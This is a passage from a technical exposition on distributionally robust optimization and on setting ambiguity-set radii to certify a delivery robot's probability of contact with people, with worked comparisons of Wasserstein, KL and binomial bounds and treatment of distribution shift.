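| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 1 | 1% |
| 4 or more | 2 or more | 0.5% |

The tests and the radius are the same in every row. If she feeds raw numbers into standard software, she may choose w by accident. Measuring dropouts in seconds gives a bound of 2%. In milliseconds, the same dropouts lie 500 units from harm and no longer affect the calculation, so the bound is 0.5%. To justify a value of w, she would have to argue that an extra second of blindness is as large a departure from the tests as w metres of margin.

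The metric needs care even with a single coordinate, because a robot that fails to detect a person may go straight from a margin of 5 metres to contact. To allow for this, she can cap the distance between any two outcomes at 1 metre. Every episode is then at most 1 metre from contact under this metric, and the bound rises to 1%. Setting the distance between any two different outcomes to 1 turns Wasserstein distance into total variation and also gives 1%. Both choices make the bound safer against sudden failures, but they discard the evidence that most episodes stayed well clear of people.

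### Average budgets and hard limits

The distance so far is of order 1, which limits the average distance moved. The distance of order p limits the average of its p-th power:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[d(X,Y)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The sorting procedure also works for Wasserstein distance of order p, with each episode's distance raised to the power p and a budget of Nεᵖ. A larger p penalizes long moves more heavily. In the limiting case, order ∞, no probability may move farther than ε. The worst-case expected loss is then the average, over the data points, of the largest loss within ε of each one, so the upper probability of harm is the share of episodes that came within ε of harm.

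| Radius ε (m) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50% | 0.0025% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.25% | 0 |
| 1 | 24.4% | 7.0% | 0 |
| 2 | 44.4% | 23.7% | 1.0% |

The figures on the right are smaller because the same radius admits fewer distributions at a higher order, not because the evidence is better. Suppose the true distribution matches the campaign except that one episode in 1,000 ends in contact instead of at 2 metres. Its distance from the empirical distribution is 0.002 metres at order 1, 0.063 at order 2 and 2 at order ∞. An engineer who switched from order 1 to order 2 and kept a radius of 0.01 metres would exclude this distribution.

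Order ∞ suits an error with a hard limit. If the distance sensor is accurate to within 0.1 metres, a set of that radius contains every distribution that sensor error could have hidden. The set doesn't account for rare kinds of episode that the campaign missed, because any distribution with a positive probability of contact is at least 2 metres from the centre. The zeros in the last column are therefore as misleading as the zero from KL(Q‖centre). Order 1 is the safer choice for unseen harm, since moving a small probability all the way to contact adds little to the average distance.

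### Reshaping the ball

An ordinary Wasserstein set puts a single limit on how far a distribution can be from the reference distribution, so the worst case can use the whole allowance where it does the most harm. The set also often contains distributions that the engineer has good reason to reject. Two recent lines of work replace the single limit with separate ones.

In *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) assume that the uncertain quantities split into independent components. They put a Wasserstein set around each component's empirical distribution, then form a combined set of all products that take one distribution from each component set. If each component set k contains its true distribution with confidence 1 − βₖ, the combined set contains the true joint distribution with the product of these confidences.

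Their radius also shrinks much faster as the number of samples, N, grows. For an ordinary set in d dimensions, with d at least 3, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/d), so halving it for six measurements takes 64 times as much data. If the six measurements form two independent groups of three, the rate depends only on the size of the larger group, and 8 times as much data is enough.

Requiring independence makes the combined set non-convex, as in the example of the steel ball and plate. Chaouach and colleagues therefore propose a second, convex set, which limits the transport cost in each component but doesn't require the components to be independent. When both sets have the same centre, the second contains the first, so it keeps the confidence guarantee.

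Using a credal set in the strict sense may give a much looser bound on harm. Suppose a robot hits someone only if two independent detectors both fail, and each detector has a margin to failure distributed like the margins in the test campaign. With a radius of 0.01 for each detector, the upper probability of a single failure is 0.5%. Over the first set, the upper probability of a double failure is the product, 0.0025%. Over the convex set, the sorting argument gives 0.34%, because the set includes distributions under which the detectors' failures are correlated.

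The smaller figure is valid only if the detectors are independent. Darkness or dust might disable both at once, and then even the 0.34% would not be guaranteed, because the centre combines the two test records as if the detectors were independent.

*Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) divides the range of outcomes into regions instead. Each region has its own budget for moving the probability that starts there, and that budget cannot be used to move probability out of another region. For the robot, the engineer could allow 0.002 metres for margins below 3 metres and 0.008 metres for the rest. The first budget is enough to move one episode from 2 metres to contact, and the second is enough to move two from 4 metres. The bound is 0.3%, compared with 0.5% for a single budget of 0.01 metres.

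The paper proves that the set is convex and that it has a dual with one multiplier per region. At order 1, the worst case can be computed with a convex program under essentially the same conditions as for an ordinary Wasserstein set. The paper does not yet have a theorem for choosing the budgets so that the set contains the true distribution with a stated confidence. Instead, it calibrates them by simulation over an assumed family of distributions.

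In their test, a planner placed two fire stations in a long, narrow city after seeing 100 incidents. Both kinds of set were calibrated to 70% confidence. Over 100 repetitions, the local budgets gave a lower true cost 93% of the time for one station and 68% of the time for the other.

This is good evidence about decisions, but a certifier needs the worst-case value, which the comparison does not measure. The three local budgets were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109, which add up to more than the ordinary set's radius of 0.319. The local set can therefore include distributions that the ordinary one excludes, and its bound could be higher for some harms. The division of the robot's budget has the same weakness. The 0.3% relies on allowing only 0.002 metres for the region nearest contact, where the engineer has just ten episodes to support that figure.

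## Setting the radius from test data

So far the engineer has accepted her radii without checking them. But the radius largely determines the bound. For the delivery robot, a Wasserstein radius of 0.001 metres gives an upper probability of contact of 0.05%, and a radius of 1 metre gives 24.4%. She can use a thousand test episodes to choose the radius. Some methods use the episodes to make the set contain the true distribution, while others only require the reported bound to be at least as high as the true probability of contact.

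### Guarantees at a given sample size and in the limit

Write Ĵ for the bound that the engineer computes from N independent episodes, and P for the true distribution. A finite-sample guarantee states that

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]\le \hat J\,\big)\;\ge\;1-\beta$$

for every N and for every P that meets the stated assumptions. As in the confidence reading of an ambiguity set, the probability refers to repeated campaigns. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call Ĵ a certificate and the probability on the left its reliability. An engineer would like a low certificate with a high reliability, and every method in this section gives up some of one for the other.

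An asymptotic guarantee means that the probability approaches 1 − β as N grows with P held fixed, but it doesn't specify how large N has to be. For a loss such as travel time, which varies moderately in every episode, a thousand episodes may well be enough. For a contact rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand episodes contain one contact on average, which is too few for the limit to be a good approximation. Running more episodes does not help if the engineer then tries to certify a proportionally lower rate, because the expected number of contacts stays the same.

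### Making the set contain the true distribution

A set that contains P with probability at least 1 − β gives such a guarantee for every loss at once.

To apply it to a Wasserstein set, the engineer needs to know how far the empirical distribution of N samples is likely to be from P. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take the answer from a theorem that Fournier and Guillin published in 2015. Suppose that each outcome has m coordinates and that very large outcomes are sufficiently rare, which is automatic on a bounded range. A suitable radius is then

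$$\varepsilon_N(\beta)=\left(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max(m,2)},$$

once N is large enough to make the fraction at most 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how quickly the tails fall off. Two-dimensional outcomes need a slightly more complicated formula.

In one dimension the radius falls like 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. In m ≥ 3 dimensions it falls more slowly, like N^(−1/m). With ten measurements per episode, halving the radius takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data, so an engineer with a thousand episodes would need about a million. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this rate is essentially the best possible, so a better proof would not meaningfully improve it. The rate is slow because turning a continuous distribution into N points means moving all its probability to recorded outcomes, and in ten dimensions even the nearest of a thousand points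 is usually far away.

She can avoid the problem by reducing each episode to a single number before she builds the set. The robot's margin is already a summary of thousands of sensor readings, and contact depends on the margin alone, so a set of distributions over margins is enough. On a line, the Wasserstein distance is simply the area between two cumulative distribution functions, where F(z) is the probability of a margin of z or less. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the vertical gap between the true function F and the empirical one F_N, with constants that anyone can evaluate:

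$$\Pr\left(\sup_z|F_N(z)-F(z)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2N}}\right)\ge 1-\beta.$$

With N = 1,000 and β = 5%, the gap is at most 0.043. Over a scale of 10 metres the area is therefore at most 0.43 metres, and a ball of that radius contains the true distribution with 95% confidence. The sorting procedure now has a budget of about 430 metre-episodes. The ten episodes at 2 metres use 20 of them, and the rest covers 102 of the episodes at 4 metres, so the upper probability of contact is 11.2%.

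Using a Wasserstein ball loosens the bound here. The inequality alone limits the true probability of contact to at most 0.043 above the observed share, which gives a bound of 4.3%. The ball constrains only the total area, so the worst case can concentrate at contact the deviation that the inequality spreads along the whole scale. The ball therefore includes distributions that the inequality rules out.

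Chen and colleagues use the same inequality to find their region of likely outcomes, and their result is similarly conservative. With a thousand episodes set aside for the purpose, 95% confidence and a region that includes all of them, they could certify only that at least 95.7% of the true distribution's probability lies inside the region. A bound derived for that one region would be much tighter. It would put at least 99.7% of the probability inside at the same confidence, because fewer than 5% of thousand-episode campaigns would leave more than 0.30% beyond their most extreme episode.

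Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also prove that the bound converges to the true value if β shrinks at a suitable rate as N grows, for example like exp(−√N). This requires that when outcomes approach a limit point, the loss at that point is no lower than the value the losses approach, and they show by example that this condition matters. The robot's loss would violate it if harm meant a margin strictly below half a metre. If the robot always stopped at exactly half a metre, its true probability of harm would be 0. But every ball of positive radius would contain a distribution under which the robot always stops slightly closer, so the bound would stay at 100% however long she tested.

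They do not recommend using the theoretical radius in practice. Its constants are loose, so the ball fails to contain P much less often than β allows, and the formula uses nothing from the data except the sample size. As with KL sets, the bound can also hold even when the ball does not contain P.

### Asking only for a valid bound

The average of a single loss over N episodes fluctuates by an amount of order 1/√N, however many coordinates the outcomes have. A radius of the same order ought to be enough if the engineer cares only about that loss.

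Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, proves this without passing to the limit. His main assumption about P is a transportation-information inequality, which says that for some constant τ and every distribution Q,

$$W(Q,P)\le\sqrt{\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

A distribution that is many metres from P must then also be many nats from it. For one fixed loss that changes by at most L per metre, the reasoning takes four steps:

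1. If the test data understate the expected loss by s, the empirical distribution must lie at a Wasserstein distance of at least s/L from P.
2. By the assumption, every distribution whose expected loss is that low has a divergence from P of at least s²/(L²τ).
3. Sanov's theorem, a basic result on large deviations, says that data from P resemble such distributions with probability at most exp(−N × divergence). For a single expected loss this holds at every N.
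4. Setting exp(−Ns²/(L²τ)) equal to β and solving for s gives the correction.

With probability at least 1 − β, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_N}[\ell]+L\sqrt{\frac{\tau\ln(1/\beta)}{N}}.$$

The square root serves as the radius in the earlier formula for Lipschitz losses. The number of coordinates affects it only through τ. On a range of diameter D, Pinsker's inequality gives τ = D²/2. If an episode had ten coordinates that each spanned 10 metres, D would be 31.6 metres and the radius would be 1.22 metres after a thousand episodes. Halving that radius would take four thousand episodes in total, compared with a million for the first method.

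Gao extends the result to families of losses, such as one loss for each setting of a controller. The radius then grows with the square root of the number of adjustable parameters, and the bound is the worst case plus a remainder of order 1/N.

The theorem requires a loss with a bounded slope at order 1, or a smoothly changing gradient at order 2, and the indicator of contact has neither. The engineer can use a ramp instead, if she chooses it before seeing the data. A ramp that falls from 1 at contact to 0 at 4 metres has slope 1/4 and averages 0.5% over the campaign. The radius of 0.39 metres adds 9.7 percentage points, giving a bound of 10.2%. In one dimension, this barely improves on the 11.2% from the first method.

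The other drawback is the remainder, which in one version of the theorem is at least 2/N, or 0.2 percentage points for a thousand episodes. That would be negligible in an average travel cost, but it is two thirds of the 0.30% that the engineer gets from counting.

Blanchet and several co-authors had earlier derived radii of order 1/√N using the Wasserstein profile function, which gives the shortest distance from the empirical distribution to any distribution under which a quantity of interest takes a given value. For the robot and a contact probability q of up to 1%, that distance is 2q metres, since creating contacts with the least movement means shifting episodes from 2 metres to 0. If the true rate were 0.30%, a ball of radius 0.006 metres, about a seventieth of 0.43, would include a distribution with that rate.

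In their work the quantity is usually the optimal decision, so they look for the smallest ball that, with the stated confidence, contains some distribution whose optimal decision is also optimal under P. As Gao objects, their calibration is valid only as N goes to infinity with the number of coordinates fixed. The robot's case is harder, because the engineer can't use a campaign without contacts to estimate how the observed contact rate fluctuates. She can choose the radius 0.006 only because she already has the 0.30% from counting.

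Kuhn and colleagues report a related 2023 result by Blanchet and Shapiro. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√N, the robust bound behaves in large samples like the plain average, so it offers no protection against sampling error. If the radius shrinks more slowly, the shape of the set affects the bound more than the noise in the data does.

### The least conservative method

The two methods above set the size of a Wasserstein set. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, instead search over methods for the one that gives the lowest bounds. They assume finitely many possible outcomes and N independent samples. They define a predictor as any continuous function that turns the empirical distribution into an estimate of a decision's expected cost, and say that it disappoints if the true expected cost is higher than the estimate. They require the probability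 of disappointment to fall at least as fast as exp(−rN), whatever the true distribution is, and look for the smallest predictor that meets this requirement.

Exactly one method keeps the probability of underestimating the expected cost to about exp(−rN) without setting its estimate higher than necessary. Its estimate is the worst-case expected cost over all Q with KL(centre‖Q) ≤ r, where the centre is the empirical distribution. This follows from Sanov's theorem, which says that if Q is the true distribution, a sample of size N looks like a distribution P′ with probability of about exp(−N × KL(P′‖Q)). If a method's estimate for such a sample is below the expected cost under some Q with KL(P′‖Q) < r, then when that Q is true, the method underestimates the cost with probability greater than exp(−rN). The estimate must therefore be at least as high as the expected cost under every such Q, and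 the worst case over the set is the lowest estimate that meets this requirement.

The result is impressive because neither ambiguity sets nor the direction of the divergence appeared in the question. Van Parys and colleagues note that most earlier papers on relative-entropy sets used the other direction, which leaves out unseen harm.

But their criterion keeps r fixed as N grows, which is not what a certifier wants. With r = 0.003 nats, a thousand clean episodes give a bound of 0.30% with an error level of 5%. After ten thousand, the bound is still 0.30% and the error level is about 1 in 10 trillion, so the extra testing has only added confidence the certifier didn't need. They say that the set is not meant as a confidence region for P. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Bennouna and Van Parys later recovered convergence to the true value by letting the error level fall more slowly.

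### Likelihood sets and counting

An engineer who fixes β instead can solve exp(−rN) = β for the radius:

$$r=\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{N}.$$

For a thousand episodes and β = 5%, the radius r is 0.0030 nats. If the campaign has no contacts, the upper probability of contact is then 1 − exp(−r) = 1 − β^(1/N), or 0.30%. This equals the exact binomial bound, which is the contact rate at which a campaign with no contacts has probability β. The equality holds for any N. If the campaign contains contacts, the likelihood bound is still valid at every N by Chernoff's inequality, but it is somewhat higher than the exact binomial bound.

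Many statisticians would choose a smaller radius. Owen's theory of empirical likelihood uses the distribution closest to the data among those with the true expected loss. Its divergence, multiplied by 2N, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A one-sided 95% bound uses the 90% point of that distribution, 2.71, so r = 2.71/(2N) = 0.00135 nats. For the clean campaign, this radius gives 0.135%, the large-sample bound rounded to 0.14% earlier.

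A robot with a contact rate just above 0.135% completes a clean campaign 26% of the time, so the real error rate is 26% instead of 5%. The approximation improves as contacts accumulate:

| Contacts in 1,000 episodes | Exact binomial bound | Likelihood set, r = ln(1/β)/N | Likelihood set, chi-squared radius | Real error rate at the chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.135% | 26% |
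| 1 | 0.47% | 0.57% | 0.36% | 12% |
| 10 | 1.69% | 1.98% | 1.61% | 7% |

More clean episodes do not help. After a million of them, the chi-squared bound is 0.000135%, but a robot with a contact rate just above that still has a 26% chance of producing a million clean episodes. For any fixed contact rate, the error level tends to 5% as the number of episodes N grows, but the N needed depends on the contact rate, which is unknown.

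Anyone who copies the radius from a survey should also check the factor of 2. Kuhn and colleagues divide the chi-squared quantile by N, but with the divergence as they define it, the divisor should be 2N. Their version doubles the radius and would give 0.27% here.

### The test campaign at 95% confidence

The moment bound also needs a correction for sampling error, because the engineer estimated the variance from the same thousand episodes. The quadratic (1 − z/5)², which gave the ordinary Chebyshev bound of 2.24%, never exceeds 1 on the scale from 0 to 10. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of bounded quantities can stray from its expectation, so it applies here and adds √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), or 3.87 percentage points. She has to choose the 5 before the tests, and the middle of the scale is a natural choice.

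The last column shows what each method would report after a million clean episodes with margins in the same proportions.

| Method, β = 5% | 1,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial bound | 0.30% | 0.0003% |
| Likelihood set, r = ln(1/β)/N | 0.30% | 0.0003% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, read at contact | 4.3% | 0.14% |
| Quadratic moment bound with Hoeffding correction | 6.1% | 2.4% |
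| Wasserstein ball from the same inequality (ε = 0.43 m, then 0.014 m) | 11.2% | 0.68% |

Better corrections would narrow the gap a little. The empirical Bernstein inequality (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) uses the sample variance and lowers the moment bound for the thousand episodes from 6.1% to 3.5%. No correction can take it much below the 2.19% that exact moments give. The Wasserstein bound does fall towards zero, but it would take about five million clean episodes to reach the 0.30% that counting gives after a thousand.

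For one fixed system and independent tests, there is a simple argument that no method can improve on the direct binomial bound without further assumptions. Suppose a method reported 0.25%, rather than 0.30%, after every clean campaign. A robot with a contact rate of 0.28% completes a clean campaign about 6% of the time, and the method would be wrong each time. A different method could report less than 0.30% only when the margins seem reassuring. But a robot can have reassuring margins in every episode without contact and still hit somebody in 0.28% of episodes. To do better, the engineer has to assume a link between near misses and contacts, and the campaign cannot test that assumption.

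The larger sets support more conclusions than counting, which bounds the probability of only one event. The Wasserstein ball contains the whole distribution of margins with 95% confidence, so the engineer can also conclude that the true mean margin is at least 4.57 metres, or bound the expected value of any graded loss she thinks of afterwards. If contact is the only harm that matters, she does not need a set that large.

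### Cross-validation and the bootstrap

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise choosing the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap, and Gao notes that practitioners often use cross-validation. Chen and colleagues use validation data to choose their contamination fraction when they have no samples from deployment.

In cross-validation, the engineer divides her log into, say, ten parts of a hundred episodes. For each candidate radius, she computes the best decision from nine parts and measures its average loss on the tenth. She repeats this with every part held out and keeps the radius with the lowest average loss. This is a sensible way to choose the robot's speed, because the held-out loss estimates what she wants to minimize. However, the procedure never checks whether the worst-case value is above the true one, so it can select a radius whose bound is too low if the resulting decision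 is good.

The log contains no contacts, so when contact is the loss, every radius scores zero in cross-validation. If the software breaks ties by choosing the smallest radius, it picks 0 and reports an upper probability of harm of 0.

The bootstrap simulates the sampling error directly. The engineer draws a thousand episodes with replacement from her log, measures the Wasserstein distance between this resample and the original, and repeats this many times. She sets the radius to the 95th percentile of these distances. For the test campaign, the radius is roughly 0.05 metres, which gives an upper probability of contact a little under 2%.

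That bound is much lower than the 11.2% from the theoretical radius because the bootstrap accounts for how the recorded margins vary. It is safe here because it lies well above the binomial bound, but this is not guaranteed in general. If every episode had ended with a margin of exactly 9 metres, every resample would equal the original, so the radius and the bound would both be 0, while the binomial bound would still be 0.30%. Because resamples contain only recorded margins, the bootstrap is a poor way to assess the risk of an event that has not yet occurred.

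Good results on new data do not verify a 95% guarantee for rare harm either. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, tested robust decisions for routing traffic and for choosing the lowest-cost set of links that connects a network. Decisions based on the plain average had higher costs on new data than the method had predicted, while the Wasserstein decisions had lower costs than predicted. This is evidence that the approach counters overoptimism about average costs. Verifying the guarantee would require repeating whole campaigns and counting how often the bound falls below a known true rate.

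An engineer who has tuned her robot this way can still obtain a guarantee. She freezes the design, radius and all, runs a thousand fresh episodes and counts the contacts. (Certifying on the data that guided the choice is a separate problem.)

### Episodes that are not independent

All these guarantees assume independent episodes, and real campaigns often violate that assumption. Suppose the engineer ran her thousand episodes over 100 days, ten a day, with the same volunteers and lighting within each day. In the extreme case, either all ten episodes in a day end in contact or none do. A robot with a contact rate of 1% would complete a thousand independent episodes without contact in about one of every 23,000 campaigns. If all the episodes in a day have the same outcome, it would do so in 37% of campaigns, because each campaign then contains only 100 independent outcomes.

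She can protect herself by counting days instead of episodes. If the days are independent, 100 days without contact give a 95% bound of 3.0% on the probability that a day includes a contact. The average contact rate per episode cannot exceed that probability, so 3.0% is also a valid bound per episode, whatever the dependence within a day. It is ten times the bound she would get by treating the episodes as independent. If the episodes within a day are nearly independent, 3.0% is far too cautious, but she needs a defensible model of their dependence to claim a lower figure.

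Such models exist for some kinds of dependence. Kuhn and colleagues cite 2024 work by Sutter, Van Parys and Kuhn that extends the optimality result for likelihood sets to data from certain autoregressive processes and from Markov processes, in which each outcome depends only on the one before. The divergence used to define the set depends on the process. These results also concern large samples, so they have the same weakness as the chi-squared radius when no contact has occurred.

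Counting days does not help with anything that all 100 days shared, such as the hall, the volunteers' habits or the software version. For those factors, the engineer has a single observation.

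## Allowing for deployment that differs from the tests

Suppose the robot's next job is in a hospital. Its thousand test episodes without contact limit the contact rate in the test hall to 0.30% with 95% confidence. The robot might never touch anyone in one hospital and hit somebody in half of its episodes in another. The test episodes would be the same in either case, so a method that uses only those episodes must report the same bound for both hospitals.

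The engineer therefore needs a second radius to cover the difference between the hall and the hospital, and she has to justify it with something other than the tests.

### Combining sampling error and shift

Suppose for now that she knows how large the shift can be. Wasserstein radii add, because she can carry out one transport plan after another. If P is the true distribution in the hall and Q the one in the hospital, the triangle inequality gives

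$$W(\hat P_N,Q)\;\le\;W(\hat P_N,P)+W(P,Q).$$

The ball that covers sampling error with 95% confidence has a radius of 0.43 metres. Adding 0.01 metres to allow for the shift makes the radius 0.44 metres, and the upper probability of contact from the sorting procedure rises from 11.2% to 11.5%.

Nearly all of that figure is sampling error, and she can avoid most of it by treating the two errors one at a time. A transport plan pairs every hospital episode with a hall episode. If the hospital episode ends in contact, either its partner had a margin below 2 metres or the plan moved it by at least 2 metres. No hall episode had a margin below 2 metres, so the first case has probability at most 0.30%, provided that she chose the 2 metres before the tests. If the average movement is at most ε metres, at most a fraction ε/2 of the episodes can move that far. The upper probability of contact in the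 hospital is therefore

$$0.30\%+\frac{\varepsilon}{2},$$

or 0.80% for a shift of 0.01 metres.

KL radii do not add, so a bound based on their sum can be too low. The likelihood set for the clean campaign has a radius of 0.003 nats. If the engineer added 0.01 nats for KL(P‖Q) and used a radius of 0.013, her bound would be 1.29%. A hall with a contact rate of 0.30% and a hospital with a rate of 1.83% satisfy both limits, yet the set of radius 0.013 excludes the hospital because the divergence from the centre to it is 0.0185 nats.

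The safe method again takes two steps. She bounds the contact probability in the hall, then enters that bound as p in the two-outcome KL equation, with a radius that covers only the shift. This works because q rises with p, so the largest plausible p gives the largest q. With KL(Q‖P) and a radius of 0.01 nats, p = 0.30% gives q = 1.36%. After a million clean episodes, the bound for the hall would fall to 0.0003%, but q would still be 0.18%.

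Every distribution in a KL(Q‖P) set still gives zero probability to anything that was impossible in the hall, such as a collision with someone stepping out of a doorway if the hall has no doors. A total variation set also includes distributions that give such events positive probability.

### Finding a radius for the shift

*The s-value* (2021), a paper on stability under distribution shift, advises setting thresholds according to the shift expected between settings. An engineer can estimate that shift from past deployments. Suppose the manufacturer has already moved robots from the hall to 19 customers and measured how far the distribution of margins shifted each time. If the twentieth site is exchangeable with the others, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes it from them, its measured shift will exceed all 19 earlier ones with probability at most 1 in 20. The engineer can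 then use the largest earlier shift as a radius with an error level of about 5%, but must add this to the 5% for sampling error. With only three earlier sites, the chance of exceeding them all could be 1 in 4.

These measurements are crude. Sampling noise alone can make two logs from the same site differ by several centimetres, while the distribution moves by only one centimetre if 0.5% of episodes change from near misses at 2 metres to contacts. Noise makes the measured distances between distributions too large on average, which is the safer direction for an error, but it also hides the differences that matter most for contact.

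A physical limit on how much each episode can change can give a tighter bound. If the hospital's polished floor lengthens the robot's braking distance by at most 0.1 metres, and nothing else differs, every margin shrinks by at most 0.1 metres. An episode can then end in contact in the hospital only if its margin in the hall was 0.1 metres or less. No test episode had a margin that small, so the bound stays at 0.30%. If only the average shift were limited to 0.1 metres, the bound would be 5.3%. The tighter bound depends entirely on the assumption that nothing else differs, which the engineer has to defend.

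If she can't defend any radius, she can turn the calculation round and report how much shift the certificate would survive. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) defines the stability of a system as the smallest KL shift that pushes its expected loss R to an unacceptable level y:

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P):\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\}.$$

For a harm certificate, R is the indicator of contact and y is the harm level α. Starting from a contact rate of 0.30% in the hall, the robot stays within α for at least these shifts:

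| Harm level α | KL(Q‖P) | Wasserstein distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0051 nats | 1.4 cm | 0.7 percentage points |
| 2% | 0.021 nats | 3.4 cm | 1.7 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.095 nats | 9.4 cm | 4.7 percentage points |

The stability paper describes this as more interpretable than fixing a radius, as does *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). A regulator finds it easier to name a tolerable harm level than a number of nats. But somebody still has to judge whether the hospital is within 0.0051 nats of the hall. If 10% of the test episodes were in dim light, raising that share to about 13% would use up the allowance.

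*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) observes that any statistical finding breaks down under arbitrary shifts, and proposes asking which kinds of shift break it. The analyst lets the distribution of one variable change and keeps everything else fixed given that variable. Suppose 100 of the thousand clean episodes took place in dim light and 900 in bright light. With 97.5% confidence for each figure, the contact rate is at most 3.6% in dim light and 0.41% in bright light. If half of the hospital's episodes are dim, the overall rate is at most 2.0%. An unrestricted KL set would need a radius of 0.51 nats to include that change of lighting, and its bound would be about 16%. The 2.0% bound depends on lighting being the only relevant difference between the tests and deployment.

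A shift can change the episodes themselves, for instance when a sensor gets dirty, as well as how often each kind of episode occurs. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) assigns a separate penalty to each of these two changes and searches for the combination with the smallest total penalty that raises the error to a chosen threshold. The search also gives the distribution to which the model is most sensitive, so an engineer can consider whether it could occur. Making one penalty infinite rules out that kind of change and leaves only the other.

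Robust satisficing, a relative of DRO, suits cases where she knows the direction of a shift but not its size. It sets a target for the expected loss and minimizes the rate at which the loss can exceed that target as the shift grows. The bound 0.30% + ε/2 has the same form, with half a percentage point of harm for each centimetre. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares error bounds for the two methods. The comparison favours DRO when the size is known but the direction is not, because the radius can encode the size directly, and it can favour satisficing when the direction is known and the size is sufficiently uncertain.

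### A controller that limits its own shift

An engineer can also build a physical limit into the machine. Gahlawat, Khatana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Adaptive Covariance Steering* that a moving robot's position and velocity have a different distribution at every instant. Its controller observes only one draw from each, so the sample-based formulas for a Wasserstein radius are useless here.

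*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) combines a planner with a controller that keeps the robot close to its model. The model has known linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, while the real robot is also subject to unknown forces and additional randomness. In the simulations, the controller compares the predicted state with the measured one every millisecond. It estimates the unknown force that would explain the gap, smooths this estimate with a low-pass filter and corrects its commands to compensate. A theorem guarantees that the true distribution of the state stays within a known Wasserstein distance ρₓ of the model's distribution at all times.

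The theorem needs no samples because it relies on engineering limits. The unknown forces may change only at a bounded rate as the state changes, and the unknown randomness may grow only slowly with the state. Gahlawat and colleagues assume that the constants in these limits are known. The disturbances must also act through the same channels as the controls, which excludes, for example, a sideways push on a robot that can only drive forwards and backwards.

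The planner computes a separate radius for the obstacles, ρ_z, from independent sensor samples with a stated error level, then uses a set of radius ρₓ + ρ_z around the joint distribution of robot and obstacles. Whenever it finds a feasible plan, the probability of a collision at that sampling instant is at most the chosen harm level, with the stated confidence in the obstacle data. Hakobyan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the time between sampling instants and does not hold if the planner finds no feasible plan. The guarantee also applies to each instant separately, so at a harm level of 5%, adding up the risks over twenty instants gives a bound of 100% for the trip.

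In the simulations, a robot followed four paths among moving obstacles, with 100 runs for each path and controller. A run counted as a failure if the robot collided, the planner found no feasible plan, or the computation broke down numerically.

| Path | Failures without the adaptive part | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 24% | 0% |
| Circle | 86% | 0% |
| Lissajous curve | 8% | 0% |
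| Spiral | 44% | 1% |

The improvement is large. On average, successful runs with the adaptive controller had a tracking cost 7% to 20% higher than runs on a robot that matched its model exactly. The simulations are weaker evidence for the certificate. Hakobyan and colleagues started from the certified radius and tuned it to balance caution against performance, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies to the final radii of 0.02 to 0.04. The planner also used only 40 samples, so it estimated the worst 5% of cases from two of them. A hundred runs without failure can only show that the failure rate is below 3.0% at 95% confidence.

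### Using several imperfect sources

The manufacturer may have other evidence about the hospital, such as logs from an older robot or summary statistics from a similar site. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build one ambiguity set for each source and take the worst case over the intersection. They match the type of set to the flaw in the source:

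- For bounded measurement noise, a Wasserstein set of order ∞ whose radius is the largest possible error.
- For outliers, a total variation set whose radius is the fraction of bad records.
- For samples from a shifted distribution, a Wasserstein set of order 2 whose radius reflects the shift.

Imprecise probability has the same operation, the conjunctive combination of credal sets. The intersection can give a tighter upper bound than any of the sets alone. Take the Wasserstein set of radius 0.01 metres around the test campaign, which bounds the contact probability at 0.5%, and suppose a summary from the hospital shows that the mean margin there is at least 4.995 metres. That fact alone allows a contact probability of about 50%. But moving five episodes per thousand from 2 metres to contact would lower the mean to 4.99 metres, below the hospital's minimum. The worst-case distribution must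 therefore use part of the 0.01 metres of average movement to raise other margins, which leaves enough for only 3.75 contacts per thousand episodes and lowers the bound to 0.375%.

Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because, for Wasserstein sets around recorded data, the known exact programs grow with the product of the sample sizes. Three sources of 100 observations each lead to a million combinations. Şen and colleagues instead give each set its own adjusted loss and require the adjustments to sum to zero. The sum of the separate worst cases is then a valid upper bound. In the robot example, the engineer adds a quarter of the margin to the contact indicator for the Wasserstein set and subtracts the same amount for the mean. The worst cases are 1.2525 and −1.24875, which add up to 0.00375, so the bound is exact here.

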